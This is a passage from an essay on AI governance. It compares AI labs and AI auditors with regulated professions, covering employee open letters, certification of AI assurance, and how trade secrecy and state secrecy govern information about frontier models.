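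A licence could give such employees more power. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, propose a regulated profession of "AI Architect". The architect would certify an AI product, much as a chartered engineer certifies a structure, and could face disciplinary or court action for breaking professional rules. An architect under pressure to approve a dangerous product could answer that signing would end their career. But the company could look for an architect more willing to sign, so the protection would depend on a regulator that punished careless approvals. It would also be hard to hold one person responsible for a model that hundreds of people had built.

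AI lab staff have no licensing body and have used open letters instead. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the employees wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity", since each company might otherwise fear that the other would give in.

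A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026. Willison had counted 1,324 signatories by August 2. The signatories warn that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for an immediate pause.

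These employees of rival companies were asking for a limit on their own industry's work, as a profession might. But they were not acting against management. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The military letter is therefore better evidence that staff can act independently of their employers.

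The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

Unlike a profession, the signatories had no organisation that could write a rule and discipline members who broke it, and signing did not commit them to refuse any work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for making it widely known that others also saw a possible need for coordination. He wanted labs to begin designing the tools before the government got involved. That would be closer to Wolinsky's account of medicine, in which an occupation sets its own standards and then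 seeks authority from the state.

### Turning auditors into a profession

People who check AI systems may become a profession before the people who build them do. Their work, often called AI assurance, involves measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result. For *Going pro?* (2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards or train auditors.

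The interviewees agreed that assurance needs technical, legal and risk-management expertise, which a team is more likely to have than one person. Nearly all favoured some kind of certification or accreditation. They disagreed about which activities count as assurance and who should certify the people doing it. Many suggested their own organisation as the certifier.

They also worried about what auditors would check. Several criticised ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because a company can satisfy some requirements just by having a process, however poor. Others pointed to New York City's law on hiring software, which requires a particular measure of bias but no measure of accuracy, so a program could treat every group equally and still choose the wrong people.

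Frontier models make certification harder because testing methods change quickly. One evaluator thought the methods for AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A certificate in specific methods could soon be out of date, and one general enough to last might mean little. If experienced evaluators did not bother to get certified, the certificate could even become a sign of inexperience.

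Certification could also create a new form of occupational closure. One interviewee complained that the auditing requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that most of the market had gone to the Big Four accounting firms. A similar rule for AI models could exclude small nonprofits and independent researchers. For example, a law that let only certified auditors test models would probably have prevented clearbluejar from checking AISLE's claims.

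The risk is smaller if certification covers only official audits and everyone else can still test models and publish the results. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different skills, which could keep barriers to entry low. They also conclude that any scheme needs a way to punish malpractice. Otherwise, auditors could be protected as professionals are but not disciplined for misconduct.

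Certification would not make auditors independent. Groves and colleagues distinguish second-party assurance, in which the assessor has a contract with the company, from third-party assurance, in which it does not. They admit that the distinction can be unclear. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was unpaid but would probably count as second-party, because METR had signed an agreement with OpenAI.

Representative Lori Trahan wants to give assessors public authority. Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes her proposal that the federal government accredit private organisations to work inside labs and call in regulators when a company falls short. Assessors would then depend less on invitations from labs. But accreditation would become much more valuable, giving established firms more reason to keep newcomers out.

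The interviews are better evidence of disagreements within the field than of how common each view is. Fifteen people cannot represent an industry with more than 500 companies selling AI assurance goods or services in Britain alone, and many of the interviewees had a stake in the answer. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial.

### The value of the comparison

The comparison with professions is most useful for understanding a problem that labs and doctors share. Most customers and officials cannot judge a model's dangers, so they depend on experts who have a financial stake in the answer. Freidson worried that no outsider could correct doctors if they were lenient with one another. His worry applies at least as well to a lab that chooses the tests, sets a secret threshold and decides that its own model has passed.

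The labs' present lack of a monopoly does not rule out the comparison with a profession, because American medicine once lacked one too. Most states passed medical licensing laws in the late nineteenth century, and the profession strengthened its control after the Flexner report of 1910 by promising to correct the failings the report had exposed. AI companies could seek a similar bargain, offering tests and cooperation in return for rules that smaller or foreign competitors could not meet.

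One objection to comparing the leading labs with a profession is that members of a profession share an interest in limiting their numbers, while the labs compete for customers. OpenAI gains when Anthropic restricts a model that OpenAI can match. Doctors also limit who may offer treatment, whereas labs want to sell most of their products to as many customers as possible. The comparison may also be too generous to the labs, because it implies duties to clients and the public that they have never accepted. It is therefore more useful for understanding the danger of letting labs judge themselves than for predicting how long their control will last.

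### Trade secrets and state secrets

Trade secrecy explains the labs' silence about training methods more simply than professional control does. The law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not protect the owner from a competitor who discovers the same thing independently. A soft-drink company can sell its drink to everyone while hiding the recipe, but it loses its advantage if a rival works the recipe out. OpenAI's secrecy about how it trained GPT-4 fits this pattern, and so do the 27 answers in which Anthropic told the transparency index's researchers that information was proprietary.

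Safety explains two of the labs' decisions better than ordinary trade secrecy does. A company concerned only with keeping its methods secret would have sold Mythos Preview to anyone who could pay, but Anthropic restricted it, which also brought the company publicity. The major labs also share the Virology Capabilities Test, although competitors would normally keep a valuable test to themselves.

The government's framework more closely resembles state secrecy. Officials decide who may see classified information, usually based on whether a person has a security clearance and needs to know it. The framework's tests and threshold are secret in the same way. Anthropic's Specialized Access also somewhat resembles this system, since the company reviews applicants with the US government. But American officials cannot classify what Moonshot or Z.AI discovers in China.

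State secrecy can also have clearer rules than this framework does. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning any secrets. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* makes a similar complaint about the Fable 5 shutdown, in which a few people acted in private, based on reports the public could not read.

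The same fact can fall under several of these regimes. An unreleased model's score on a hacking test may be a trade secret for its developer, part of a classified assessment for the NSA, and confidential under an outside evaluator's contract. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model has no right to see the score until a competitor produces a similar model, officials declassify the assessment, or the contract expires. By contrast, the hospital's doctors can read the label of every drug they prescribe.
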